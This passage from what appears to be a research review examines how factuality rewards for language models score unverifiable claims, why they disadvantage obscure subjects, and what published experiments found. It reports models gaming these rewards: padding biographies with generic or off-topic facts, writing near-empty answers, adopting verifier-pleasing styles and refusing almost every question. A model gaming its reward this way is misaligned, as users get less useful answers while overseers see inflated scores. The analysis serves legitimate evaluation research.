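Incomplete evidence may explain part of this gap, because less is written about rare entities. In the same study, adding Wikipedia search results and linked pages to the evidence raised the scores of Llama and Qwen on these entities. A low score on a rare entity can therefore mean the model is wrong, the evidence is incomplete, or both.

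Giordano and Razniewski (2026) found in *Beyond Questions* that an entity's popularity had no consistent effect on factual precision. They asked models to write all they could about an entity and checked the statements against its Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents. As popularity rose, precision increased from 0.37 to 0.48 for DeepSeek V3.2 but fell from 0.69 to 0.62 for GPT-5.4, though GPT-5.4 also reproduced more of the facts in the reference documents. GPT-5.4 may make riskier claims about popular entities, which it has more information about.

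But their test shows little about truly obscure entities, since every entity had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters. In a check on 100 entities, the 20 documents used as evidence contained an estimated 41% of the information in a set of 200 documents, so some of the statements counted against the models were probably true and could have been confirmed by a longer search.

Questions with known answers avoid the problem of thin sources, because the grader doesn't have to search for evidence. Amatya and colleagues gave their untrained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. It declined to answer 81% of them and got 18% of the rest right. The model is probably more accurate on the details in a typical biography, which are easier, but the result shows that a small model can be wrong most of the time on facts it barely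 knows, even when it chooses to answer.

### Why no fixed value works everywhere

A better source lowers q for the same model and answers because it confirms many true claims but refutes few false ones, so a larger share of the remaining claims are false. In the speculative figures above, about 12 of the 22 claims that Wikipedia left unsupported were true, or 55%. The web confirmed 7 of those 12, leaving 5 true claims among the remaining 15, or 33%.

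A more obscure subject also leaves more claims unverifiable, but q probably falls because the model is more likely to be guessing. A developer therefore can't tell from a large unverifiable share alone whether to give those claims more or less credit. The share could be large because the search for a well-known scientist was poor or because the model invented details about an unknown one.

Giving unverifiable claims half credit would be about right for Llama's biographies checked against Wikipedia, if the 55% figure is roughly correct, but too generous for the same biographies checked against the web. For GPT-5-mini's articles, half credit would be too strict if Wikipedia contradicts one in six false claims, and about right if it contradicts one in 23. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the truth.

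## Are the labels biased against obscure people, places and things?

Suppose a model writes equally accurate biographies of a film star and a village potter. A reference source will probably confirm most of the claims about the star and far fewer about the potter, because fewer people have written about him. This could bias the labels in three ways. A filter may remove the potter from the training data. If he stays in, comparing two of his biographies may favor the worse one or produce no label. If the label depends on a fixed score threshold, all his biographies may fall below a threshold that suits better-documented subjects.

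Researchers describe their filters, so there is direct evidence of the exclusion. The evidence for the other two effects is mostly arithmetic. Several studies have measured how much less a source confirms about obscure subjects, but no published study appears to have checked labels against the truth separately for obscure and well-known subjects.

### Subjects that never get a label

FactTune's training prompts cover only well-known people and common medical conditions that have Wikipedia pages. Tian and colleagues took their test subjects, 59 people and 50 conditions, from the same two lists. They measured the improvement only on well-documented subjects, so the experiment doesn't show what happens with obscure ones.

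For their binary reward, Chen and colleagues start with a wider range of prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between real users and OpenAI's models. They use GPT-4.1 to pick the prompts that call for checkable facts, then drop those with fewer than three retrieved web pages.

The filter may be stricter for obscure subjects because that search uses the known answer to the prompt as its query. For these subjects, the known answer is more likely to be vague or partly invented, in which case Google may find few matching pages even when a search for the subject's name would find many.

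In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) measured how many of the things chatbot users mention have a Wikipedia page. They extracted names from the same WildChat conversations, removed names with several meanings, and searched Google for the rest. This left 7,917 entities with about six usable web pages each. For 52% of them, those pages did not include a Wikipedia article. Under FactTune's rule, about half of these entities could never become training prompts.

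The 52% could be slightly too high, because an entity counts as lacking a Wikipedia article if Google ranked the article below the top ten results. But Zhao and colleagues also removed entities for which they found no usable page. Few of those can have had a Wikipedia article, so the share without one is probably higher among everything users mentioned. Removing ambiguous names also removes people who share a name with someone better known.

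Chen and colleagues test long answers on *WildHallucinations* and on biographies. Subjects with no usable web pages are thus missing from the training prompts and from at least one of the two tests, so the reported results can't show how the model does on them.

If unverifiable claims count as false, a subject the source doesn't cover produces no preference pair even without a filter, because its answers all tie at 0. The filter mainly changes the mix of examples, so that most are about subjects many people have written about.

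### How much less a source confirms about obscure subjects

Let p be the share of an answer's claims that are true. Let c be the coverage, the share of claims on which the source holds evidence that could settle them. Assume that the source covers true and false claims equally well and that the verifier makes no mistakes. The source then supports a share cp of the claims, refutes c(1 − p) and leaves 1 − c unverifiable. If unverifiable claims count as false, the expected score is

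cp.

An answer that is 90% true therefore scores 0.72 when coverage is 0.8 and 0.18 when coverage is 0.2.

GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia articles show how fast coverage could fall. Wikipedia supported 94.0% of their claims one link from the starting topic and 56.0% six links away. If p barely changed, as Saeed and Razniewski believe, c fell from 0.96 to 0.57. But if Wikipedia seldom contradicts false claims, p fell too, and the lower scores for answers about distant subjects are partly justified.

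Those percentages cover only subjects with a Wikipedia article, and 49% of the sampled subjects six links from the start had no article. If a pipeline kept these subjects and found no support in Wikipedia for any claim about them, the average share of supported claims at six links would be about 29%.

DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B show the same decline as GPT-5-mini. On 1,000 subjects that all three models had chosen, Wikipedia supported 88.6% of GPT-5-mini's claims, 85.8% of DeepSeek-V3's and 79.1% of Llama-3.3-70B's. On samples of each model's own subjects, which include more obscure ones, the figures were 10.0, 8.2 and 14.6 points lower. Among the claims that Wikipedia could confirm or refute, the share that were true fell by at most 1.1 points.

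*WildHallucinations* found a similar pattern two years earlier in older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Its strict score gives an answer 1 if the web pages support every claim and 0 otherwise, including when the model declines to answer. All eight models scored lower on entities without a Wikipedia page, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o dropped the most.

This kind of score magnifies small differences in coverage. GPT-4o's answers contained about 27 claims on average. If the source supports each claim independently with a probability of 95%, it supports all 27 in about 25% of answers. At 90%, it does so in about 6%. The score also drops when a model declines to answer more often, which is arguably the right response to an unfamiliar name.

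Zhao and colleagues also grouped entities by rarity, roughly measured by how improbable a small language model rated each name. Models without web search scored much lower on rarer names, while the scores of models with web search dropped less. So the pages about rare entities seem to contain enough to confirm a good answer, which suggests that the models without web search did worse partly because they knew less. The comparison is imperfect because a model that searches the web may copy from the same pages that the checker reads. The two Command R models, which search the web, still scored lower on entities without a Wikipedia page.

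A manual check also suggests that most claims marked unsupported were real errors. For 50 entities, Zhao and colleagues reviewed every claim by three models that the checker had marked unsupported. Depending on the model, 19% to 27% of these claims were not errors. The search had missed the evidence for 11% to 16% of the claims reviewed, and the verifier had misjudged it for 8% to 15%. The results pool all 50 entities, so they don't show whether the checker wrongly rejects claims about obscure entities more often.

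Studies of newer models differ on how much obscurity matters. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* found that factuality scores rise strongly with an entity's popularity, while Giordano and Razniewski found that popularity had no consistent effect on factual precision.

### Two answers about the same subject

Comparing answers to the same prompt removes part of the problem, because low coverage lowers both scores. Suppose two answers have true shares p₁ and p₂ and the same coverage. Their expected scores differ by

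c(p₁ − p₂).

The more accurate answer still has the higher expected score, but the gap shrinks as coverage falls. For answers with true shares of 0.9 and 0.7, the gap is 0.16 when coverage is 0.8 and 0.04 when it is 0.2.

A small expected gap matters because each answer contains few claims. Suppose two answers make ten claims each, with nine true in one and seven true in the other. The source has evidence on each claim with probability c, independently of the others. The table gives the chance of each outcome under two scoring rules, rounded to whole percentages.

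| Coverage | Unverifiable claims | Better answer preferred | No label | Worse answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | count as false | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| 0.8 | dropped | 97% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2 | count as false | 47% | 24% | 28% |
| 0.2 | dropped | 39% | 50% | 11% |

When unverifiable claims count as false, lowering the source's coverage from 0.8 to 0.2 triples the share of wrong labels and leaves more pairs tied. Among the pairs that get a label, the share labeled correctly falls from 89% to 62%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Only the source changes, and the difference in accuracy between the two answers stays the same.

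Dropping unverifiable claims restores the expected order, because S/(S + R) then estimates p itself. But with coverage of 0.2, the estimate uses an average of two claims per answer, and about one answer in nine has no verifiable claims. The more accurate answer gets a perfect score 69% of the time and the less accurate one 40% of the time, so they often tie at 1.0. Half the pairs produce no label, although 79% of the remaining labels are right.

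These figures probably make dropping unverifiable claims look better than it is, because they assume that the source refutes false claims as often as it confirms true ones. If the source never refuted a claim, every answer with a supported claim would score 1.0 and there would be no labels. Real answers are also often longer than the table assumes. Biographies from the untrained model of Amatya and colleagues contained about 27 claims, and the table overstates the noise for answers of that length because chance matters less when there are more claims.

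Developers who require a minimum gap lose more of these pairs. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* uses a minimum of 0.1, well above the expected gap of 0.04, though its filters removed few prompts overall.

Like that project, Chen and colleagues kept only the widest-gap pair for each prompt, chosen from eight sampled answers, when they trained a DPO model for comparison. This helps a prompt about an obscure subject pass the filter, but it doesn't make the label reliable. When the source covers few claims, the gap may only reflect which answer happened to mention the covered facts.

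Even without bad luck, the less accurate answer can win if the source covers more of its claims. Suppose answer D is 90% true and the source covers 40% of its claims, while answer E is 70% true and the source covers 80%. When unverifiable claims count as false, D scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and E scores 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so E wins. In general, the less accurate answer wins when its proportional advantage in coverage is larger than the other's in accuracy. Here E has twice D's coverage, while D is only about 1.3 times as accurate. Dropping unverifiable claims would give expected scores of about 0.9 for D and 0.7 for E, so D would usually win.

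Answers to the same prompt can differ in coverage because some make more specific claims. One biography of a provincial architect might name three of his buildings and the years he designed them, details that only a local newspaper reported. Another might say that he was an architect, that architects draw up plans and that his town lies on a river. Any general source confirms these generic claims, so the less informative biography scores higher. If the architect were famous, the source would confirm the buildings too, and the specific biography would not score lower for including them.

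Amatya and colleagues found that generic text could score highly on the factuality reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, S/(T + 1). They trained a model with this reward, in a first run without the relevance term. Asked for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer, the model wrote that it was unsure whether it had any information about him, then described what garden designers do and named some well-known ones. This answer scored 0.93. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model gave facts about the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84. Its biography of the artist Kubota Beisen turned into a passage on Japanese art and scored 0.74. By comparison, the untrained model's biographies had an average factual precision of 0.35.

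Amatya and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how common it is. In the same study, though, 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies from each method contained at least one true but irrelevant claim, except for one method that answered in a word or two. Amatya and colleagues didn't test whether such claims are more common in biographies of obscure people. The examples also come from reinforcement learning, so the claim that generic answers win preference pairs about obscure subjects too is an inference.

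Trivial claims have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues use the checker of Min and colleagues, and note that it can split a sentence into claims such as "The University of Cambridge is a university". These claims inflate the score of any answer, but they probably matter more for an obscure subject, where the source may confirm little else.

### One threshold for all subjects

A fixed threshold holds answers about every subject to the same score, so low coverage of a subject directly affects its labels. Huang and Chen found that *FactAlign*'s threshold of 0.75 on F1@100 split the answers about evenly into desirable and undesirable, and gave better results than 0.65 or 0.85. Amatya and colleagues describe the threshold as the model's own mean score. Whether or not that is correct, the threshold is close to a typical answer's score, so subjects whose answers score lower get mostly undesirable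 labels.

The prompts probably include obscure subjects. Huang and Chen told GPT-4-Turbo to pick objects that are "very specific and niche" within each of 38 topics. They searched all of Wikipedia rather than one article, and their method also labels subjects that have no Wikipedia page.

Those labels depend on length as well as coverage. The table shows the share of claims the source must support for an answer to pass. Its last two columns use the recall formula printed in *FactAlign* and the one from Amatya and colleagues' rerun.

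| Claims in the answer | Supported share needed, recall from all claims | Supported share needed, recall from supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 60 or fewer | cannot pass | cannot pass |
| 80 | above 71% | above 84% |
| 100 | above 60% | above 75% |

An answer with 60 claims that are all supported has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6. Its F1@100 is 2 × 0.6/1.6 = 0.75, which equals the threshold but doesn't exceed it. A biography of a poet about whom only 20 facts are known therefore counts as undesirable even if the source confirms all 20. The smallest model that Huang and Chen trained averaged 67 claims per answer on their test questions before factuality training, so an answer of average length could contain only a few unsupported claims and still exceed the threshold.

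Under the printed formula, a 100-claim answer with the average share of supported claims in GPT-5-mini's articles would pass at every distance up to five links and fail at six, where the share was 56.0%. If recall counts only supported claims, the answer would fail at four links, where the share was 72.6%, and beyond. The comparison is only illustrative because these articles come from a different model and the averages don't show variation between articles.

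A single threshold can also lead to different labels for different categories of subject. In *WildHallucinations*, web pages supported an average of 67% of the claims that Llama-3-8B made about people and 86% of those it made about places. With a 75% cutoff, a typical answer about a person would fail while one about a place would pass. These averages mix famous and obscure entities, and the difference is probably due in part to the model making more mistakes about people.

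*FactAlign*'s sentence-level labels are even more sensitive to coverage, because a sentence is labeled desirable only if the source supports every claim in it. If a sentence has three claims and the verdicts are independent, this happens with probability (cp)³, where c is coverage and p is the chance that a claim is true. When p is 0.9, the sentence's chance of being labeled desirable is 53% at a coverage of 0.9 and about 5% at a coverage of 0.4, although the chance that all three claims are true is 73% in both cases.

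One result from Huang and Chen suggests that the source matters less than this. They compared their Wikipedia checker with SAFE, which uses Google Search, and found a correlation of 0.93 between the two checkers' counts of supported claims and 0.82 between their counts of unsupported claims. The correlations may be high partly because longer answers have more claims of both kinds. They would also stay high if Wikipedia consistently supported fewer claims than Google, a difference that can push an answer below a fixed threshold. Huang and Chen acknowledge that their results depend on how much the source covers.

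Scoring answers relative to others on the same prompt avoids this problem. In the version of GRPO that Chen and colleagues use, the algorithm not only subtracts the group's average reward but also divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. If all answers in the group have the same coverage, each expected score is cp, and the adjusted score is

(cp − cp̄)/(cσ) = (p − p̄)/σ,

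where p̄ is the group's average true share and σ is the standard deviation of the true shares. The coverage cancels. For example, four answers with true shares of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have expected scores of 0.72, 0.64, 0.56 and 0.48 when coverage is 0.8, and 0.18, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.12 when it is 0.2. After the adjustment, the two sets of scores are identical.

The cancellation holds for expected scores, but real scores also vary by chance. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small differences, including accidental ones, so a group about an obscure subject may change the model as much as any other group but in a less reliable direction. The cancellation also doesn't help when the answers differ in coverage, because an answer full of generic facts still scores higher than a more accurate and specific one.

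If the source says almost nothing about a subject, the rewards in a group may all be equal, at 0 when unverifiable claims count as false or at 1 with the binary reward. The subject then drops out of training even though no filter removed it.

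## What does a model learn from each treatment?

For subjects that stay in training, the habits a model learns depend on how unverifiable claims are scored. If they count as false, a model can raise its score without knowing any more, by saying less, keeping to well-documented facts or changing the subject. If developers drop those claims or let them pass, it can raise its score by replacing risky, checkable statements with inventions that no source contradicts. In the published experiments, models learn to write shorter and more generic answers. None of the experiments shows a clear case of a model learning to invent, but none reports separate results for obscure subjects, where inventing would be easiest.

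### What each rule rewards

Suppose a model writes two answers to the same prompt, each with ten claims. In the mostly unverifiable answer, the source supports 2 claims and neither supports nor refutes the other 8. In the mostly supported answer, it supports 8 and refutes 2.

| Rule | Mostly unverifiable answer | Mostly supported answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as false, S/T | 0.20 | 0.80 | mostly supported |
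| Half credit | 0.60 | 0.80 | mostly supported |
| Drop, S/(S + R) | 1.00 | 0.80 | mostly unverifiable |
| Share not refuted, (S + U)/T | 1.00 | 0.80 | mostly unverifiable |
| All-or-nothing | 1 | 0 | mostly unverifiable |

The mostly unverifiable answer is more accurate only if at least 7 of its 8 open claims are true. In follow-up checks, the share of open claims that were true ranged from under a fifth to just over half, so the last three rules probably give the wrong label here. For answers A and B earlier, S/T was the rule that probably gave the wrong label.

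Reinforcement learning shifts the model towards any kind of claim that tends to raise its score. Suppose the model adds one claim to the mostly supported answer, which scores 0.800. The table gives the expected new score for three kinds of claim: a guess with a 50% chance of being right on an obscure topic, where the source has evidence on one claim in five; a claim on the same topic that the model always gets right; and a claim that the source always covers and the model gets right 90% of the time.

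| Rule | Obscure guess | Obscure known fact | Well-documented fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| S/T | 0.736 | 0.745 | 0.809 |
| S/(S + R) | 0.795 | 0.804 | 0.809 |
| (S + U)/T | 0.809 | 0.818 | 0.809 |

Under (S + U)/T, a coin-flip guess about an obscure detail scores the same as a well-documented fact that the model is 90% likely to get right. S/T discourages the guess, but it also discourages, almost as strongly, an obscure fact that the model knows. All three rules score the known obscure fact only 0.009 higher than the guess, because the source can settle only one in five obscure claims. None of the rules can therefore teach the model much about which obscure details are true.

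Under S/T, removing any claim whose chance of support is below the answer's current score raises the score. The mostly supported answer would reach 1.0 if the model cut it down to one supported fact. Under the all-or-nothing rule, an extra claim can never raise the score, because it can only turn a 1 into a 0. None of the rules requires claims to be about the subject of the prompt.

### Whether "I don't know" pays

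A model that knows little about a subject can also decline to answer. Whether it learns to depends on how the reward for refusing compares with the rewards for right and wrong answers. The table compares four rewards for a short question, leaving out their smaller terms. S/(T + 1) is the main part of the reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. The binary reward, from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, fails an answer only if retrieved pages contradict it. The KnowRL method trains models on short questions with known answers. The fourth reward comes from *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

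| Reward | Right answer | Refusal | Wrong answer | Refusing pays if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S/(T + 1), for an answer with one claim | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | never |
| Wang and colleagues, short questions | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | below 10% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | below 67% |
| Binary, if the pages settle the answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | below 100% |

Under KnowRL, an answer with probability p of being right earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is less than the 1 point for refusing whenever p is below 2/3. Amatya and colleagues reran the method and found that this incentive can be strong. In four of their training runs, the model ended up refusing 97% to 100% of questions, though a run that followed the published recipe more closely kept refusals at about 0.2%. They also tested KnowRL's released model on 500 SimpleQA questions. It refused 93.0% of them, up from 10.2%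 before training, and its right answers fell from 9 to 2. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7% because the measure leaves out refusals.

The binary reward also taught models to decline, with better results. On PopQA, a set of short questions about entities of varying popularity, the larger model trained by Chen and colleagues declined 55.2% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When they made the model answer every question, guessing if necessary, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had not forgotten what it knew.

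This incentive depends on the pages contradicting wrong answers. Suppose they contradict only one wrong answer in five about an obscure person. A model that doesn't know the answer would then score 0.8 on average by guessing and 1 by refusing. The gain from refusing is a fifth of what it would be if the pages contradicted every wrong answer. Chen and colleagues also penalize the model for drifting from its original behavior, and that penalty could outweigh such a small gain.

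S/(T + 1) has the opposite effect, since a plain refusal contains no claims and scores 0. Adding 13 supported claims on any subject raises the score to 13/14, or 0.93, which explains the high score of the Diego Suarez biography that drifted to garden designers in general. Amatya and colleagues give other examples from the same training run. For Alexandre Hohagen, the model explained the origins of his first name and surname and scored 0.75. For Rangi Te Kanawa, it described the career of the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa instead and scored 0.67. In both cases the model also admitted that it knew little or nothing about the person, and it would have scored 0 if it had stopped there.

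These examples show what the reward credits, but not how much of the habit training caused. Amatya and colleagues later repeated the run with a relevance term worth up to 0.1, and the results were much the same. In that second run, removing irrelevant claims lowered the model's count of supported claims by 1.1 per biography, compared with 1.4 for the untrained model. The experiments that researchers at Meta ran to develop the reward are better evidence that training can cause drift.

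### Rewarding the share of supported claims

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. They had a larger model write 7,000 prompts that resembled real users' questions but needed factual knowledge to answer. They sampled ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts and fine-tuned the model on the answer to each with the highest factual precision. They used the other 4,000 prompts for either DPO or reinforcement learning.

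Reinforcement learning requires a score for every new answer during training, and the original *VERISCORE* program took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues sent its requests in parallel and cut this to under five seconds. They used the original program to test the finished models on six sets of prompts. They also had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won.

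| Training | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| First stage only | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

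After the first stage, the model's answers were more accurate but contained a quarter fewer supported claims. Chen and colleagues had picked the most precise of ten answers regardless of length, and short answers are easier to get right. The DPO model, trained on pairs of answers whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%, didn't lose detail overall, but GPT-4o preferred its answers only 37.8% of the time.

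The length limit removes one shortcut but leaves others, since the more precise of two equally long answers may simply contain safer, more general sentences. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether this caused the low win rate, but they did find it in reinforcement learning. Of the versions in the table, the one trained for precision and detail had the highest precision and the most supported claims, but also the lowest win rate. When they read its answers more closely, they found that it had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Judged by factual precision alone, it would have seemed the best model.

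Adding a relevance term with a weight of 0.1 raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by less than two points. Chen and colleagues chose this as their main model and set the weight of the detail term to zero. On biographies, supported claims rose from 10.3 to 14.8 per answer while precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so the model's gains can't all come from saying less.

Across the six sets, unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. Most of the claims that disappeared were probably false, since the untrained model is small. Some were probably true claims that a Google search couldn't confirm, and training discouraged both kinds for the same reason. The published figures don't show how many of each there were.

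### Rewarding answers that nothing contradicts

The other main experiment comes from Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who developed the binary reward. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons before answering, using several methods, including DPO and reinforcement learning with a *VERISCORE* reward, which is the share of claims that the evidence supports. The hallucination rates below are the percentage of claims that the evidence doesn't support. AlpacaEval is a general test that uses a judge model to compare answers to ordinary instructions, and higher scores are better.

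| Training | Hallucination rate, biographies | Hallucination rate, *WildHallucinations* | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 47.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.0 |
| *VERISCORE* reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 45.8 | 29.2 | 53.9 |

The binary reward gave the lowest hallucination rate on biographies and reduced the AlpacaEval score by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for the *VERISCORE* reward. On *WildHallucinations*, the two rewards were practically equal. The accuracy advantage was larger with the smaller Qwen3-4B: 14.6 points on biographies and 3.7 on *WildHallucinations*.

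The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so the number of unsupported claims fell from about 21 to 5. This suggests the model did not learn to fill its biographies with inventions that no page contradicts. Doing so should have raised its hallucination rate, since the test counts unsupported claims as errors.

The all-or-nothing part of the reward probably explains why. If the pages contradict each claim with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, an answer with 30 claims passes 21% of the time and one with 14 claims passes 49% of the time. The model therefore gains by cutting claims, especially the ones it is least sure of. It can't tell in advance which doubtful claims the pages will cover, so it has a reason to drop them all.

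Taken further, this incentive leads to answers that say almost nothing. When Chen and colleagues set the penalty for drifting from the original model to 0.001 in one test, the model learned to earn the reward with very short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. So the penalty partly serves the same purpose as the relevance term in Meta's reward.

The treatment of unverifiable claims is only one of several differences between the two rewards in the table:

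- The binary reward gives 0 for a single contradiction, while the *VERISCORE* reward gives partial credit.
- The binary reward skips claim extraction, while the *VERISCORE* reward checks each extracted claim against four short passages.
- A refusal passes under the binary reward, whereas it has no supported claims to earn credit from *VERISCORE*.
- Training with the binary reward ran for about 2,000 steps. Chen and colleagues stopped the *VERISCORE* run at 1,000, because the model's general abilities were getting worse.

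They also don't describe a relevance term in their *VERISCORE* reward. In Meta's experiments, adding one raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, so the lack of one could account for much of the drop on AlpacaEval.

### An all-or-nothing reward that requires support

Wang and colleagues combined all-or-nothing scoring with the opposite treatment of unverifiable claims. For long answers, their reward is 1 if the reference documents support every claim and 0 otherwise. They subtract up to 0.2 if the answer gives little information and up to 0.2 for faults such as repetition.

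An answer loses much less for being thin than for containing one unsupported claim. A short, fully supported answer with no extra detail scores 0.8. Suppose a detailed answer has 15 claims and the documents support each with a probability of 98%. All 15 pass about 74% of the time, so the detailed answer scores 0.74 on average, less than the short one. The gap is wider for obscure subjects, where the documents might support only half of a model's true claims.

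After training, Qwen3-4B's answers to biography prompts fell from 16.6 claims to 5.2, and the share of correct claims rose from 28.7% to 52.2%. That works out to about 4.8 correct claims per answer before training and 2.7 afterwards, so the model made fewer true claims as well as fewer false ones. Wang and colleagues found that it refused about 30% of these prompts.

Wang and colleagues got better results from another version, in which the model summarized its reasoning and the summary was checked too. Its answers contained 8.0 claims on average, of which 75.7% were correct, or about 6.1 per answer. A strict rule therefore doesn't always reduce the number of correct claims, though on the same prompts the number fell from about 3.8 to 3.1 in both versions of a second model, MiMo-7B.

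Under the binary reward, Qwen3-8B kept nearly all its supported claims. The difference from these results doesn't establish that strict scoring makes a model lose more true statements than lenient scoring, because the two teams also used different prompts, documents and judges, and Wang and colleagues left out the penalty for drifting from the original model.

### What happened when other researchers reran the methods

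*Only Say What You Know* uses both rewards as baselines for its own method, calibration-aware generation. That method checks each step of a model's reasoning against web results and labels the step reliable if the results support enough of its claims. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to rely only on reliable steps, and the model trains on the result. Unverifiable claims count against a step, so the model learns to leave them out, and its answers became 56% to 63% shorter. The table gives F1 scores, which penalize very short answers, averaged over five sets of prompts.

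| Model | Untrained | *VERISCORE* reward | Binary reward | Calibration-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Results from the two rewards never differ by more than 0.7 points, although one treats unverifiable claims as false and the other does not penalize them. The choice of model matters much more. Both rewards added about 6.5 points to Llama-3.1-8B and changed the two smaller Qwen models by less than a point.

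The result for Qwen3-8B is hard to reconcile with the original experiment. Based on the claim counts that the University of Washington team reported for biographies, F1@26 should rise from about 0.31 to 0.43. In *Only Say What You Know*, the same model's biography score went from 39.9 to 40.1 with the binary reward. The two studies tested with different verifiers and may have trained on different prompts, but there is no evidence that either difference explains the gap. The baselines may also have been tuned less carefully than the new method, as baselines often are.

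Amatya and colleagues carried out the broadest rerun. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of five published methods and tested every version the same way. Besides the methods already described, they included FAITH, which trains a model on short answers together with an estimate of whether the model knows the answer. The table shows the results for biographies and for two sets of short questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions).

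| Method | Supported claims / all claims per biography | Factual precision | SimpleQA questions declined | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 / 27.6 | 0.351 | 81% | 42% |
| Lin and colleagues | 10.6 / 23.5 | 0.338 | 85% | 42% |
| Huang and Chen | 11.7 / 27.1 | 0.343 | 81% | 44% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 / 29.8 | 0.281 | 82% | 40% |
| Chen and colleagues at Meta | 10.1 / 25.4 | 0.342 | 41% | 23% |
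| FAITH | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.374 | 0% | 17% |

No method made the model substantially more accurate. FAITH has the highest precision on biographies because it answers in a word or two. The Meta reward produced one small, statistically significant gain, raising the biography F1 score from 0.325 to 0.342 with irrelevant claims filtered out. That gain was no longer significant when Amatya and colleagues raised the number of claims needed for full recall from 20 to 23.

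The factuality scores also seem to have had little influence on behavior. Most of the changes came from the first training stage, in which the model imitates example answers. The version trained with the Meta method declined 42% of SimpleQA questions after that stage and 41% after reinforcement learning. Across the methods, reinforcement learning changed precision and F1 on long answers by less than three points. This may be because the examples had already fixed the length and format of the answers.

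These results don't prove that the methods fail at full scale. Amatya and colleagues ran the Meta method for 400 steps, about 11% of the published training, and trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They trained each version once, so they can't tell how much the results vary between runs. The untrained model's biography precision was about 36% in their tests and 25.9% in Meta's, although both teams used *VERISCORE*. This ten-point gap makes the gains in the two studies hard to compare.

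The same kind of reward on the same Llama model raised precision by 23 points in its developers' tests, raised F1 by about 6.5 points in *Only Say What You Know*, and made no clear difference in the shortened rerun. Some gain seems likely with enough training, but its size is uncertain.

### Experiments that change only one thing

To find out what a model learns from the treatment of unverifiable claims, researchers would have to change only that treatment. One experiment comes close, in which Chen and colleagues at the University of Washington tested (S + U)/T in place of the share of supported claims.

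The arithmetic above suggests that this reward should encourage guesses about obscure topics. Chen and colleagues instead report that the model wrote correct but less relevant statements and that its AlpacaEval score fell. They give the results only as points on a chart and don't count the unverifiable claims in the model's answers, so the experiment gives no direct evidence on whether the model also invented more.

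Chen and colleagues also tested two rewards that change the form of the score. One turned the *VERISCORE* reward into a pass or fail at 0.5, and the model still learned to exploit style. The other still checked the whole answer but replaced pass or fail with a rating from 0 to 10, and the model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated higher. They conclude that the binary reward works because it judges the answer as a whole and gives no partial credit. If they are right, letting unverifiable claims pass may have had little to do with its success.

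None of these teams came close to isolating the effect of the reference source, which would mean training two copies of a model with the same answers, verifier and scoring rule and changing only the source. Amatya and colleagues checked finished biographies against both Wikipedia and the web, but this shows how the source affects a test score, not how it would affect what a model learns.

### Training and testing on the same source

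Even a clear gain in factuality scores can be misleading if researchers use the same source for training and testing. A model that learns to choose facts covered by Wikipedia will score better when checked against Wikipedia, whether or not more of what it writes is true.

Suppose 70% of a model's claims are true, and Wikipedia covers half of the true ones. Factual precision is then 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. After training, the model prefers better-known facts, so Wikipedia covers 80% of its true claims, and precision rises to 0.56. The apparent error rate falls from 65% to 44%, so a paper would report nearly a third fewer errors, although 30% of the model's claims are still false.

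FactTune is the clearest example. Tian and colleagues reported that it made 58% fewer factual errors on biographies and 40% fewer on medical questions than Llama-2-Chat, Meta's conversational version of the same model. They scored both the training and test answers against Wikipedia. The test covered different people and illnesses, so the model couldn't have memorized the answers, but it could have learned which kinds of fact an encyclopedia tends to include, such as birthplaces and career dates, and which it tends to leave out.

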